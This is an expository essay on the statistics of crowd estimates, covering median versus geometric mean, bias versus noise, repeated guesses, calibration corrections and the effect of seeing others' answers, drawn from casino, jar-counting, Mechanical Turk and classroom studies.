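For skewed guesses, the median is an alternative to the geometric mean. If the logarithms of the guesses are symmetric, both estimate the same value, so the better choice is the one with less noise. *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses*, by Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin, gives the standard large-crowd formula for the variance of the median, 1/(4f²n), where f is the density of the guesses at their centre and n is the number of people. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the median needs 57 per cent more people than the geometric mean to be equally precise. But *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) notes that the logarithms of guesses often follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. In that case, the formula implies that the median needs only half as many people as the geometric mean.

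The logarithms of the casino guesses had an approximately bell-shaped distribution, which favours the geometric mean. A buyer with a smaller and less serious crowd might still prefer the median. Galton, as quoted by Ugander and colleagues, objected that the arithmetic mean gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness", and the geometric mean only reduces that power. A joke in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten put the distance from Paris to Moscow at seven million light years. If that answer replaced one accurate answer in a hundred, the geometric mean would rise by almost half, while the median would hardly move. The geometric mean also becomes zero if anybody answers zero.

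### When noise equals bias

The same bias and noise formula applies on the logarithmic scale, where the bias b is the logarithm of the ratio of the geometric mean to the true number. The paper doesn't calculate the crowd size at which noise equals squared bias, but its published figures are enough to approximate it. Subtracting b² from the mean squared error of a single guess leaves s², and the crowd size is s²/b².

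| Year | Bias, b | Squared bias | MSE of one first guess | People at which noise equals squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −0.21 | 0.045 | 3.12 | 69 |
| 2014 | −0.38 | 0.144 | 3.07 | 20 |
| 2015 | +0.62 | 0.385 | 3.45 | 8 |

This calculation is approximate because it combines data from two groups. The bias is based on all players' entries, while the error of a first guess is based only on the roughly 60,000 players a year who entered more than once. Players could also talk to one another, which may have increased the error they shared.

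Single guesses were about equally scattered in all three years, so bias explains nearly all the difference between 69 and 8. A buyer would have got a worse estimate from the smaller crowd, since an average of eight people in 2015 would typically have been wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.35 for an average of 69 in 2013. With the 11 workers of the previous section, noise would have been six times the squared bias in 2013 but only 0.7 times in 2015.

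The containers of 2014 and 2015 held similar numbers of objects, 23,363 and 22,186, but the crowd's geometric mean was about a third too low in 2014 and nearly twice the true number in 2015. With more than 150,000 players in each year, chance would account for a difference of only about 1 per cent. The objects were different, and chips may be harder to count by eye than pearls, but the data aren't enough to identify the cause. Multiplying the crowd's answer by 1.46 would have corrected the 2014 estimate, but the same adjustment in 2015 would have increased the error from 86 per cent too high to 172 per cent too high.

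The logarithmic errors nearly cancel over the three years, averaging +0.01. The shared error therefore looks more like one that changes from question to question than a constant bias that a buyer could subtract. If it does change this way, the correlation between two players' errors is about 0.06, and the effective crowd size can never exceed about 17. Three containers are far too few to estimate that cap precisely, but even a cap several times higher would be tiny compared with a crowd of 160,000.

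### Asking the same person again

Many players entered repeatedly, so the contests also show whether a buyer could save on recruitment by asking each person more than once. Averaging one person's guesses, which psychologists call the wisdom of the inner crowd, improves accuracy. The table compares this with averaging the guesses of two different people, a result calculated from the bias and spread above.

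| Year | MSE, first guess | MSE, second guess | MSE, average of one person's two | MSE, average of two people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 1.58 |
| 2014 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| 2015 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 | 1.92 |

To explain the gap, van Dolder and van den Assem split the error of each guess into three parts. The first is the population bias b, which everybody shares. The second is a personal bias that a player carries from one guess to the next, with variance τ² across players. Someone who misjudges the depth of the container will probably do so again tomorrow. The third is momentary noise, new with every guess, with variance σ². (The σ² of earlier sections was the whole spread between people, which is now s² = τ² + σ².)

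Averaging one guess each from n different people shrinks both of the last two parts, leaving an MSE of

b² + (τ² + σ²)/n.

Averaging t guesses from one person shrinks only the momentary noise:

b² + τ² + σ²/t.

If that person could go on guessing for ever, the last term would vanish and b² + τ² would remain. Setting this equal to the error of n different people gives τ² = (τ² + σ²)/n, and so

n = 1 + σ²/τ².

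Averaging one guess each from this many people is as accurate as averaging endless guesses from one person. The number equals 1/ρ, the cap on the effective size of a crowd with correlated errors, where ρ is now the correlation between one person's own guesses, τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The formula assumes that people don't improve with practice, but second guesses in the contests were more accurate than first ones. To remove the effect of this learning, the researchers averaged each player's guesses in random order. The average of endless guesses from one person would then be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people, which means that personal bias varied about twice as much as momentary noise. With learning included, the range was 1.59 to 2.06 people.

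Waiting helps because people forget how they arrived at their first answer. For two guesses made at the same moment, the correlation was above 0.8 and averaging cut the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and averaging cut the squared error by about 30 per cent. Among players whose guesses had a median gap of more than six days, averaging endless guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.94 to 2.48 people with learning included, or 1.65 to 1.75 without it. Even a model that allows unlimited time between guesses gives no more than 1.99.

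These comparisons are imperfect because the players chose when to guess again, and those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. The prize also gave players a reason to vary their guesses, since two identical guesses can't win twice. But deliberate variation around a best guess would add to what looks like momentary noise and make repeat guesses seem more useful than they are, so the advantage of asking new people would probably be larger without it.

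If personal bias varies twice as much as momentary noise, getting a second answer from every worker reduces the noise in the average as much as recruiting 20 per cent more workers. A second answer is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than a fifth of what a new worker's answer costs. With a budget of 20 answers to a question as hard as the casino's, asking 20 people once leaves noise of a factor of about 1.5, asking ten people twice leaves 1.65, and asking four people five times leaves 2.1. Waiting weeks before asking again would make second answers as useful as recruiting a third more workers, but the buyer would have to find the same people again.

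Better instructions for the second guess don't make averaging with oneself more accurate than averaging with another person. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* (Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda, 2023) asked Japanese participants questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked what people in general would answer. Averaging the two answers improved on the first for 93 of 150 participants, but it did not beat averaging two people's answers. Asking for four guesses at public opinion instead of one did not reduce the error further. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) asked 285 online workers about the lifespans, brain weights and other properties of animals, and tried several ways of prompting a second estimate. Averaging with a stranger's answer came closer to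 the truth in 49 to 51 per cent of comparisons, and averaging with one's own second answer did so in 41 to 44 per cent; the rest were ties. The advantage looks smaller than in the casino, partly because this measure counts wins and ignores the size of the errors.

A second number from the same worker can also indicate how sure that worker is. Ugander and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers guess how many dots an image contained, and in some rounds allowed two guesses at once, with only the closer one counting towards their bonus. The less sure a worker is, the further apart the two guesses should be. The researchers took the midpoint as the worker's estimate and gave more weight to workers whose guesses were close together. For images with more than 50 dots, the weighted crowd estimates had significantly lower error than unweighted ones from single guesses. When the analysis included workers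 who had lost all their points, the result was weaker for the median and no longer significant for the mean. A third guess brought no clear benefit.

### From Paris to Moscow

The blogger Scott Alexander compared averaging one person's guesses with averaging different people's, using the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. About 6,900 readers guessed it twice in one survey. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that the typical first guess was off by 918 km and the typical second guess by 967 km. Averaging a reader's two guesses gave an error of 916 km, while averaging the guesses of two randomly paired readers gave 714 km. After Alexander removed impossible answers, averaging in a reader's second guess still cut the error by only 13 km.

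The survey's wording may have made the second guesses less accurate. The instructions were to assume that the first answer was wrong by a non-trivial amount, and several readers whose first guess had been close said afterwards that this led them to guess further from the truth.

Alexander also fitted a curve to the errors of crowds of different sizes:

1/error = 2.34 + 1.8 ln(n).

The post gives no unit, but the numbers make sense if the error is a fraction of the true distance. The curve then gives an error of 693 km for two people and 234 km for 100. The error keeps falling as the crowd grows, and Alexander calculated that the whole population of the Earth would get within 50 km. He pointed out that he had assumed this continued improvement when he chose the equation, and that even an infinite crowd could be off by 100 km because of a distorted map, for instance.

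The survey shows signs of such a floor. If readers had shared no bias, the error should have fallen with the square root of the crowd size, as one of them remarked, from 918 km for one person to about 92 km for 100 people. It fell only to about 240 km, and the crowd of all 6,900 readers did worse than the average crowd of 100. The error of the full crowd is the best evidence available of the shared bias, because noise in a crowd of 6,900 is about an eighth of the noise in a crowd of 100. Alexander set this result aside because it was a single data point.

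The smaller crowds probably looked better because of how Alexander averaged their errors. He also used the geometric mean for this, which gives great weight to any crowd whose estimate happens to be almost exactly right. If the noise in each crowd is as large as the shared bias and follows a bell curve, the geometric mean of the crowds' errors is 19 per cent below the bias, even though their mean squared error is twice the squared bias.

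The casino results can be misread in a similar way. In 2015, the squared error for a crowd of different people had a floor of 0.39, which is an overestimate of 86 per cent when converted back into casino chips. That floor looks small on a scale where one guess has a squared error above 3, and Alexander read the published graphs as showing that the crowd's error approaches roughly zero.

### Twelve practice questions

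Practice with feedback can remove the shared bias that remains after averaging guesses from more people or repeat guesses from the same person. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed 63 Mechanical Turk workers boxes of asterisks for two seconds each and asked how many asterisks were in each box. The boxes held 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100, and each number came up ten times in random order. Another 62 workers did the same task after answering 12 practice questions and being told the right answers. The researchers measured errors as shares of the true number and fitted the curve a/t + b, where t is the number of guesses averaged, a is the part of the squared error that averaging removes and b is the part that remains.

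| Workers | Guesses averaged | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | from different people | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Untrained | from one person | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Trained | from different people | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Trained | from one person | 0.005 | 0.021 |

Before training, averaging endless guesses from one worker was about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two workers, a somewhat larger benefit than in the casino. After training, the equivalent was about 1.3 workers, and Fiechter and Kornell found no benefit from averaging a worker's own answers. Trained workers gave nearly the same answer to the same number every time. They still differed from one another, so averaging across people continued to help.

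Training also changes how many people are worth asking. Averaging the guesses of about two untrained workers reduced the noise to the level of the squared bias. With trained workers it took about eight, because training had reduced the shared bias much more than the noise. The figure of eight is rough because the remaining bias was small and hard to measure.

The larger crowd is therefore a sign of better judges. A single trained worker had a squared error of 0.027, or about 16 per cent, while an unlimited crowd of untrained workers would still have had a squared error of 0.045, or 21 per cent. The trained workers had also learned more than what range of numbers to expect, since someone who answered 75 every time would have had a squared error of 0.069. But the practice questions closely resembled the real ones, and a buyer can train workers this way only with similar items whose true values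 are already known.

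## Objects in a jar: correcting a bias that is known in advance

Fiechter and Kornell removed most of a crowd's bias by training its members on questions with known answers. A buyer can instead use such questions to measure the bias of untrained workers and correct the crowd estimate afterwards. The correction works only if the crowd's errors follow a pattern from one question to the next.

Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, looked for such a pattern in guesses at the number of objects in a jar. They recruited 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe, showed each of them one of five jars and offered a cash prize for the closest guess. For every jar, the natural logarithms of the guesses roughly followed a bell curve, so two numbers describe each set of guesses: the centre of the logarithms, m, and their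 spread, s. Both rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the true number, T:

m = 0.87 ln T + 0.68

s = 0.16 ln T − 0.30.

The median guess should be close to exp(m). Because the slope of 0.87 is less than 1, the median falls further below the true number as the number of objects grows. The mean should be close to exp(m + s²/2), and the growing spread raises it. The table shows what the two lines predict for a very large crowd.

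| Objects in the jar | People who guessed | Predicted median | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 36 | 63 (18% too high) | 67 (24% too high) |
| 139 | 51 | 144 (4% too high) | 163 (17% too high) |
| 659 | 602 | 559 (15% too low) | 735 (12% too high) |
| 5,897 | 69 | 3,770 (36% too low) | 6,810 (16% too high) |
| 27,852 | 54 | 14,500 (48% too low) | 35,500 (28% too high) |

The mean of the real guesses was too high for four of the five jars, and the median was too low for four. Neither was consistently more accurate.

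### Running the lines backwards

To correct a crowd's median, M, we look for the true number that would have produced it:

T = exp((ln M − 0.68)/0.87).

Correcting a mean, A, takes both lines, since the mean depends on the spread as well as the centre. Substituting them into ln A = m + s²/2 gives a quadratic equation in ln T, and its solution is

ln T = (√(0.6386 + 0.0512 ln A) − 0.822)/0.0256.

Kao and colleagues also tried a maximum-likelihood method, which uses every guess. It calculates how probable the whole set of guesses would be for each possible value of T and picks the value that makes them most probable.

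For the jar of 659 objects, the lines predict a median of 559. Its logarithm is 6.33. Subtracting 0.68 and dividing by 0.87 gives 6.49, which converts back to 659. The other formula also converts the predicted mean of 735 to 659. A real crowd won't match the lines exactly. If 25 people had a median of 500, the corrected estimate would be 579, which is closer to 659 but still too low.

In simulated crowds, each of the three corrected estimates was closer to the truth than the mean, the median and three other standard averages in 58 to 78 per cent of comparisons. The maximum-likelihood method did best and the corrected median worst. The guesses in these simulations came from the fitted lines, which favours the corrections. When Kao and colleagues drew from the real guesses instead, the gains were smaller, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard averages. The maximum-likelihood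 method lost much of its accuracy when simulated people adjusted their guesses to one another's, while the corrected mean hardly changed.

The gain depends on crowd size because the correction also increases the noise. Dividing by 0.87 raises the noise variance of the logarithms by 32 per cent. The effect is easiest to calculate for the geometric mean, which approaches the same value as the median here. For the jar of 659 objects, the typical errors are as follows.

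| People asked | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.33 | factor of 1.31 |
| 100 | factor of 1.20 | factor of 1.09 |
| 1,000 | factor of 1.18 | factor of 1.03 |

Going from 100 people to 1,000 barely improves the estimate unless the bias is corrected, because the bias otherwise hides the reduction in noise. The correction starts to help at 7 people for this jar, and at about 50 for the jar of 139 objects, where the median has little bias to remove.

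Small crowds can do better without a correction, depending on how close to the truth the buyer needs the estimate to be. For crowds of four guessing at 22,026 objects, Kao and colleagues found that the geometric mean was the least likely of the eight estimates to be within 40 per cent of the truth, but the most likely to be within 75 per cent. On the fitted lines it is about 46 per cent too low, so it comes within 40 per cent only when random error pushes it up. But it has less noise than a corrected estimate, so it is rarely off by more than 75 per cent.

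Fitting the lines also requires guesses. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood method beat the median after the lines were fitted to 20 guesses, and beat all five standard averages after about 80. The corrected median needed at least 175. With real guesses, all three methods needed about 200.

### What a few known answers are worth

Calibration questions are questions with known answers that a buyer uses to measure a crowd's bias. The simplest way to use them is to average the crowd's errors on k such questions and subtract the result from its next estimate. How well this works depends on how much the shared error changes from question to question. Let b be its average and v its standard deviation. Without a correction, the mean squared error of n people is

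b² + v² + σ²/n.

After the correction it is

(v² + σ²/n)(1 + 1/k).

The correction removes the standing bias b, but the average of k errors is itself uncertain, and the 1/k term accounts for that uncertainty. The correction therefore helps only if k is larger than (v² + σ²/n)/b².

The table applies this to the invented question from the first section, with a spread of 30 and a standing bias of 5. The shared error is the same on every question in one column and varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 in the other.

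| Method | Typical error, constant bias | Typical error, varying bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, no correction | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 people, no correction | 5.1 | 15.8 |
| 100 people, 1 calibration question | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| 100 people, 5 calibration questions | 3.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 people, 20 calibration questions | 3.1 | 15.7 |

If the bias is constant, one calibration question reduces the error more than 900 extra people would, and five reduce it to 3.3, which is lower than any number of extra people could achieve. Five questions require 500 extra answers from the same 100 people, but the buyer can reuse the result on later questions. If the bias varies, correcting with one question makes the estimate much worse, and even five add some error. The calculation assumes that each person's own deviation is independent from question to question. If people have lasting tendencies of their own,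 having the same people answer both the calibration questions and the target question subtracts those tendencies as well.

Whalen and Yeung (2015), in *Using Ground Truths to Improve Wisdom of the Crowd Estimates*, found both a benefit and a risk in correcting the estimates of Mechanical Turk workers. They asked 101 workers for the populations of 20 American metropolitan areas and another 100 for the box office takings of 20 films. They then gave a statistical model between 1 and 19 of the true answers, which it used to correct the crowd's estimates of the rest. One version of the model applied the same correction to every worker, and another fitted a separate correction to each.

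| Method | Error, cities | Error, films |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 26% | 46% |
| Same correction for all workers, 19 known answers | 22% | 24% |
| Separate correction for each worker, 19 known answers | 21% | 20% |

The common correction had an error of 690 per cent with one known city and still 62 per cent with five, about twice the error of the plain mean. The model had to fit a curve because city populations vary so widely, and a curve fitted to one or two cities can be very wrong for the others. The separate corrections avoided this problem and beat the plain mean for any number of known answers. Whalen and Yeung used the known answers to adjust every worker's estimates rather than to pick out the best workers.

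Calibration questions must therefore resemble the real one in subject, size and wording, and the same kind of people must answer them. Kao's formula for the median would have increased the casino crowd's 2015 overestimate from 86 per cent to more than 300 per cent.

### Choosing which guesses to show people

Knowing a bias in advance can also help a crowd revise its own guesses. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) started from 98 questions in an earlier study. On these questions, the median of the logarithms of people's guesses was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value, so when the true value was 10,000, the median guess tended to be about 4,000. The factor was almost the same for general knowledge questions as for counting objects by eye.

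The researchers put 36 questions to 216 students in groups of 12. Each student answered alone, saw between 1 and 11 of the other members' guesses, and answered again. Every student went through three conditions. In the first, they saw guesses chosen at random, and in the second, those closest to the group's median. In the third, the researchers divided the logarithm of the median by 0.9, converted the result back to an ordinary number, and showed the guesses closest to it. If a group's median was 4,000, its members saw the guesses nearest to 10,000. This method doesn't require knowing the true answer to the question.

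Second guesses were more accurate than first guesses in all three conditions. The crowd's overall bias fell most when students saw guesses near the corrected value. Seeing guesses near the median reduced it no more than seeing random ones. Accuracy improved in every condition partly because students gave more weight to guesses above their own than to guesses below.

A buyer who only wants the crowd estimate doesn't need the second round. Jayles and colleagues also divided the logarithm of every first guess by 0.9, which improved the crowd's accuracy about as much as the second round did. This correction made individual guesses less accurate, because it stretched people's errors along with their answers, so the advantage of showing people selected guesses is mainly for the people themselves. The measure of crowd accuracy was lenient, because it took the median error over all the questions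 together, so overestimates on some could cancel underestimates on others. The experiment shows that the consistent bias shrank, but the crowd may still have been far off on individual questions.

### What skewed guesses might reveal

Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, argued that the skew of a crowd's guesses shows which way the crowd is wrong, which would make calibration easier. Skew is positive when the guesses have a long tail on the high side and negative when the tail is on the low side.

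In Nash's model, a person judging an ox's weight starts from the weight of a typical ox and then looks at several features, such as its shoulders or how far its ribs show. Each feature moves the guess up or down by a fixed amount. Suppose there are ten features worth 40 lb each, and eight suggest a heavy ox and two a light one. Someone who reads them all correctly will guess 240 lb above the typical weight, which is the right answer. If people read each feature correctly with probability p, their average adjustment is 2p − 1 times the right one. When p is 0.8, their average guess is 144 lb above the typical weight, which is 96 lb too low.

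The same mistakes also skew the guesses. Most features of this ox suggest a high weight, so misreading one usually lowers a guess, and the guesses have a tail on the low side. An unusually light ox would produce a tail on the high side and an average that is too high. Skew should therefore be negative when the crowd underestimates and positive when it overestimates.

Nash tested this on 3,053 sets of economists' forecasts of American growth, unemployment, inflation and house building. The correlation between skew and error had the predicted sign in all six groups of forecasts, but it was significant in only three and ranged from −0.01 to −0.37. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, repeated the test separately for short-range and longer-range forecasts of gross domestic product and found no significant correlation at any range.

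A laboratory experiment gave clearer support. In *Sequential sampling, magnitude estimation, and the wisdom of crowds*, Nash (2017) had 32 students estimate the areas of 210 circles, showing them the correct answer after each one. The group underestimated when its guesses had negative skew and overestimated when they had positive skew. Nash corrected the mean for each circle using the size of this effect, estimated from the other 209. The correction reduced the error slightly for groups of every size. On Nash's fitted curves, the typical error of the best-sized group fell from about 425 pixels to 410, for circles that averaged 7,764 pixels. The correction also needed many calibration questions, which Nash could have used to correct the mean directly, as Kao and colleagues did. The experiment didn't compare the two methods.

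The model also fits the shape of Galton's Plymouth data, and fits it best with five experts for every novice. That ratio agrees with Perry-Coste's suspicion that most entrants knew cattle. But a correction for skew would have made the mean of those guesses less accurate. The mean was right to the pound, whereas the skew of −0.41 should mean that it was too low.

### Candies, beans and the pages of a book

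José Fontanari's group at the University of São Paulo doubts that crowds are usually accurate. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) describes the three experiments whose errors appeared in the first section, which used a jar of candies, a paper strip and a book. Reia and Fontanari add a fourth, with a bag of beans, and give the variance of the guesses. Dividing that variance by the squared error of the mean gives the approximate crowd size at which noise equals squared bias.

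| Quantity | Students | True value | Mean guess | Error | Students the mean beat | People at which noise equals squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% | 78 |
| Weight of a bag of beans | 97 | 1.75 kg | 1.91 kg | 9.1% | 84% | 23 |
| Candies in a jar | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% | 4 |
| Pages in a book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% | fewer than 1 |

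The figure for the strip is the least certain because chance could easily explain an error that small. For the book, the shared bias was larger than the typical difference between students, so even a single guess contained more bias than noise.

Nobre and Fontanari also drew smaller groups from the same students and counted how often a group's mean came within 5 per cent of the truth. For the strip, larger groups succeeded more often. For the candies, groups of five did best, succeeding 14 per cent of the time, and groups of 20 or more did worse than one student chosen at random. The full crowd's mean was 16.5 per cent too low, so a group could come close only if its noise cancelled the bias, which is less likely in larger groups because they have less noise. The expected squared error still falls as the group grows, so this result is not a reason to hire only five people.

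Fontanari and colleagues conclude from results like these that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, because people retell the story of the ox and forget the failures. In 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean beat every forecaster in 1.7 per cent of cases and most forecasters in 67 per cent. A larger analysis by the same group, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, found that the mean had an average error of 20 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for a randomly chosen forecaster and 15 per cent for the best forecaster in each contest.

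The mean was the wrong summary for the skewed guesses in the casino, but replacing it with the median doesn't help here. The candy and book guesses had long tails on the high side, yet their means were too low, and a median would normally be lower still. Nobre and Fontanari don't report the medians, but the curves they fitted to the guesses imply about 490 for the candies and 530 for the book, which would raise the errors to 23 and 32 per cent. The mean was also more accurate than the median in both of Whalen and Yeung's experiments, again because most workers guessed too low and a few very high guesses pulled the mean back towards the truth. Among the economists, the mean and median were almost equally accurate.

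Another reply is that a crowd can be wise in the sense of beating most of its members without being accurate. The mean guess for the book was 28.4 per cent too low and still beat 63 per cent of the students. Beating most members is an even less informative test for the median, because a median is always at least as accurate as half the guesses, however wrong they all are.

The experiments therefore support the sceptics on accuracy, which varied greatly even among similar students. They don't show that the famous successes are a selected sample, since that would require a count of the unpublished attempts. Accurate crowds are also not rare. The economists' mean came within 5 per cent of the truth in 58 per cent of the contests, although individual economists were often accurate too.

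The candy jar also provides a test of the corrections, because neither Kao nor Jayles used it to fit them.

| Estimate | Candies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 531 | 16.5% too low |
| Mean, with Kao's correction | 474 | 26% too low |
| Median (approximate) | 490 | 23% too low |
| Median, with Kao's correction | 565 | 11% too low |
| Median, with Jayles's correction | 970 | 53% too high |

Kao's correction moves the mean in the wrong direction because it assumes that a few very high guesses have inflated it. The São Paulo students' mean was already too low, and their guesses had only about half the relative spread that Kao's lines predict for a jar of this size. Jayles's correction moves the median the right way but much too far. A buyer who had borrowed any of these formulas could not have told from the guesses alone which one to trust. Showing the same students a few other jars with known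 contents would have given a better basis for choosing.

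## A thousand questions on Mechanical Turk, with and without sight of others' answers

Most of the experiments so far asked about a handful of quantities, too few to show how wrong a crowd usually is. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions to workers on Mechanical Turk. They also let some workers see others' answers, which tests how much accuracy a crowd loses when its members don't answer independently.

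Student volunteers chose 20 questions at random in each of 50 subjects. In 20 of the subjects the answer was a number, such as the calories in a dish, the distance between two American cities or the price of a product on Amazon. The other 30 had categorical answers and don't matter here. Over three weeks, 1,707 workers in the United States gave about 510,000 answers, about 127 per question in each of four conditions. A timer on every question discouraged them from looking up the answers.

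Simoiu and colleagues used the median as the crowd estimate for numeric questions. When workers saw nobody else's answers, the median was closer to the truth than 66 per cent of individuals on an average question. Across all 20 questions in a subject, it did better than 86 per cent of individuals.

### Why the crowd looks better over a whole subject

On any one question, some people come closer than the median estimate through knowledge or luck, but they are mostly different people each time. For each subject, the researchers ranked everybody on each of its 20 questions, treating the median as one more worker, and then averaged each worker's ranks. Averaging removes most of the luck, so a typical worker ends up near the middle, while the median stays moderately good across questions.

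The size of the effect depends on how much workers differ in skill. If they were all equally good, each worker's rank on a question would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the average of 20 such ranks would have a standard deviation of about 6.5. A crowd with an average rank of 66 would then beat more than 99 per cent of workers over the subject. The actual crowd beat only 86 per cent because some workers were consistently good.

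For both retail prices and country populations, the median had an average rank of 62 on single questions. Over all 20 questions, it beat about 94 per cent of workers on prices but only 75 per cent on populations. If workers' average ranks follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 for prices, barely more than luck would produce, and about 18 for populations. Hardly anyone is consistently good at guessing prices, but some people know roughly how many people live in most countries.

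The 66 and the 86 describe the same medians with the same errors. The 86 is relevant to a buyer deciding whether to give a long list of questions to a crowd or to one randomly chosen worker. Neither figure measures how close the crowd came to the truth.

### What a hundred answers cost and what error they leave

The median's average relative error was 0.22, so with more than 100 people answering, it was still off by 22 per cent on average. The paper doesn't separate noise from shared bias, but the rank of 66 allows a rough estimate. Suppose that people's errors follow a bell curve with spread σ, centred a distance b from the truth. The share of people who beat a very large crowd is then

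Φ(2b/σ) − 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the part of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. If 34 per cent of people beat the crowd, 2b/σ is about 1, which makes the shared bias half the spread. Noise would therefore equal squared bias with about four people if the buyer takes the mean, or six with the median.

The same conversion gives 24 people for the São Paulo bag of beans, compared with 23 from the variance of the guesses. For the book it gives 3 instead of fewer than 1, so it is only a rough guide. It also treats every question as average, although the median beat more than 95 per cent of people on some questions and only about half on others.

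On this estimate, noise made up only about 5 per cent of the mean squared error when 127 answers were averaged. An unlimited crowd would have reduced the typical error on these questions by about 2 per cent, to slightly below 0.22.

That average combines very different questions. Six of the 20 numeric subjects asked for a year, such as when a film came out, and an answer that is 40 years off is wrong by only 2 per cent. If the error in those six subjects averaged 1 per cent, it must have averaged about 31 per cent in the other 14. Another subject asked how often people would retweet a message. If a message got 10 retweets, an answer of 300 is wrong by 2,900 per cent, and a few errors of that size can raise the average considerably.

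Workers earned 40 cents for each set of 20 questions, plus a bonus of up to 20 cents that depended on how they ranked against others. The bonus averaged 10 cents, so workers earned an average of 2.5 cents per answer, before Amazon's commission. The reported average of about $9 an hour implies that an answer took about ten seconds.

| Answers per question | Price of one question | Price of 1,000 questions | Typical error above the floor |
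|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.25 | $250 | about 25% |
| 30 | $0.75 | $750 | about 10% |
| 100 | $2.50 | $2,500 | about 3% |

The last column uses the estimate that the shared bias is half the spread. At these prices, few buyers would bother to save money by collecting fewer than 100 answers to a single question. For a list of 1,000 questions, going from 30 to 100 answers per question costs an extra $1,750 and lowers the typical error by about 6 per cent.

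### Showing workers what others had answered

In the other three conditions, workers saw information about earlier answers before giving their own. One group saw the last three answers, another saw the three with the highest self-rated confidence, and the third saw the median of all answers so far and the number of people who had answered. The first three people to answer each question saw no such information in any condition.

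| What workers saw | Individuals beaten, one question | Individuals beaten, whole subject | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 86% | 0.22 |
| The last three answers | 69% | 88% | 0.17 |
| The three most confident answers | 67% | 81% | 0.16 |
| The median so far | 63% | 81% | 0.19 |

Simoiu and colleagues compared each crowd that saw others' answers with the workers who saw none. On single questions, only showing the running median had a significant effect, and it made the crowd worse. The fall from 86 to 81 over whole subjects could be due to chance.

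To find out why, the researchers split the questions by how well the first three people had done. Those three answered without seeing anyone else's answers, so a bad start was due to chance. The crowd recovered from a bad start when later workers saw the last three answers or the most confident ones, but not when they saw the running median.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Each new worker's answer is a weighted average of the displayed figure and the worker's own opinion, with running means in place of medians to keep the algebra short. If workers give the displayed figure a weight of w, the (n+1)th answer multiplies the initial error remaining in the mean by 1 − (1−w)/(n+1). The error shrinks slowly because each new answer contains part of it. When workers see only the last three answers, the inaccurate early answers soon leave the display. The table gives the share of the first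 three workers' average error that remains in the mean of 100 answers.

| Weight on the display | Display is the running mean | Display is the last three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (workers ignore it) | 3% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% |

With a weight of 0.5, about 3,600 people would be needed to reduce the effect of a bad start to the 3 per cent that 100 independent people achieve. A buyer who shows workers a running average therefore pays for answers that mostly repeat the earliest ones.

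The harm appears in the ranks but not in the average relative error, which was highest when workers saw no one else's answers. Simoiu and colleagues don't discuss or test this difference. A few questions with enormous errors may explain it, since seeing other people's answers in any form helps a worker who would otherwise get the order of magnitude wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a running median makes a crowd worse on a typical question, but it doesn't show that it increases the average error.

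### Narrower answers that are no closer to the truth

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of seeing others' estimates in an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for each answer within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer answers. Depending on the condition, between rounds they saw nothing, the arithmetic mean of their group's last answers, or every member's answers from all earlier rounds.

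These were the heavily skewed answers mentioned in the casino section, so Lorenz and colleagues measured everything on a logarithmic scale. When students saw others' answers, the spread within their groups fell sharply over the five rounds, but the error of the group's average didn't fall significantly. In the groups that didn't see others' answers, the spread and the error stayed almost the same.

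After students had seen others' answers, the true value also lay closer to the edge of their group's range. The researchers sorted each group's 12 answers and counted outwards from the middle until the answers on either side enclosed the true value. They had to count about one answer further in each direction than before. The students meanwhile became more confident.

This is a problem for a buyer who uses the spread of the answers to decide how many people to ask. Under the rule for a target precision, halving σ cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. But here σ fell because people had copied one another, and the crowd was about as wrong as before.

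Individuals did gain from the exchange. For any set of answers,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of the answers.

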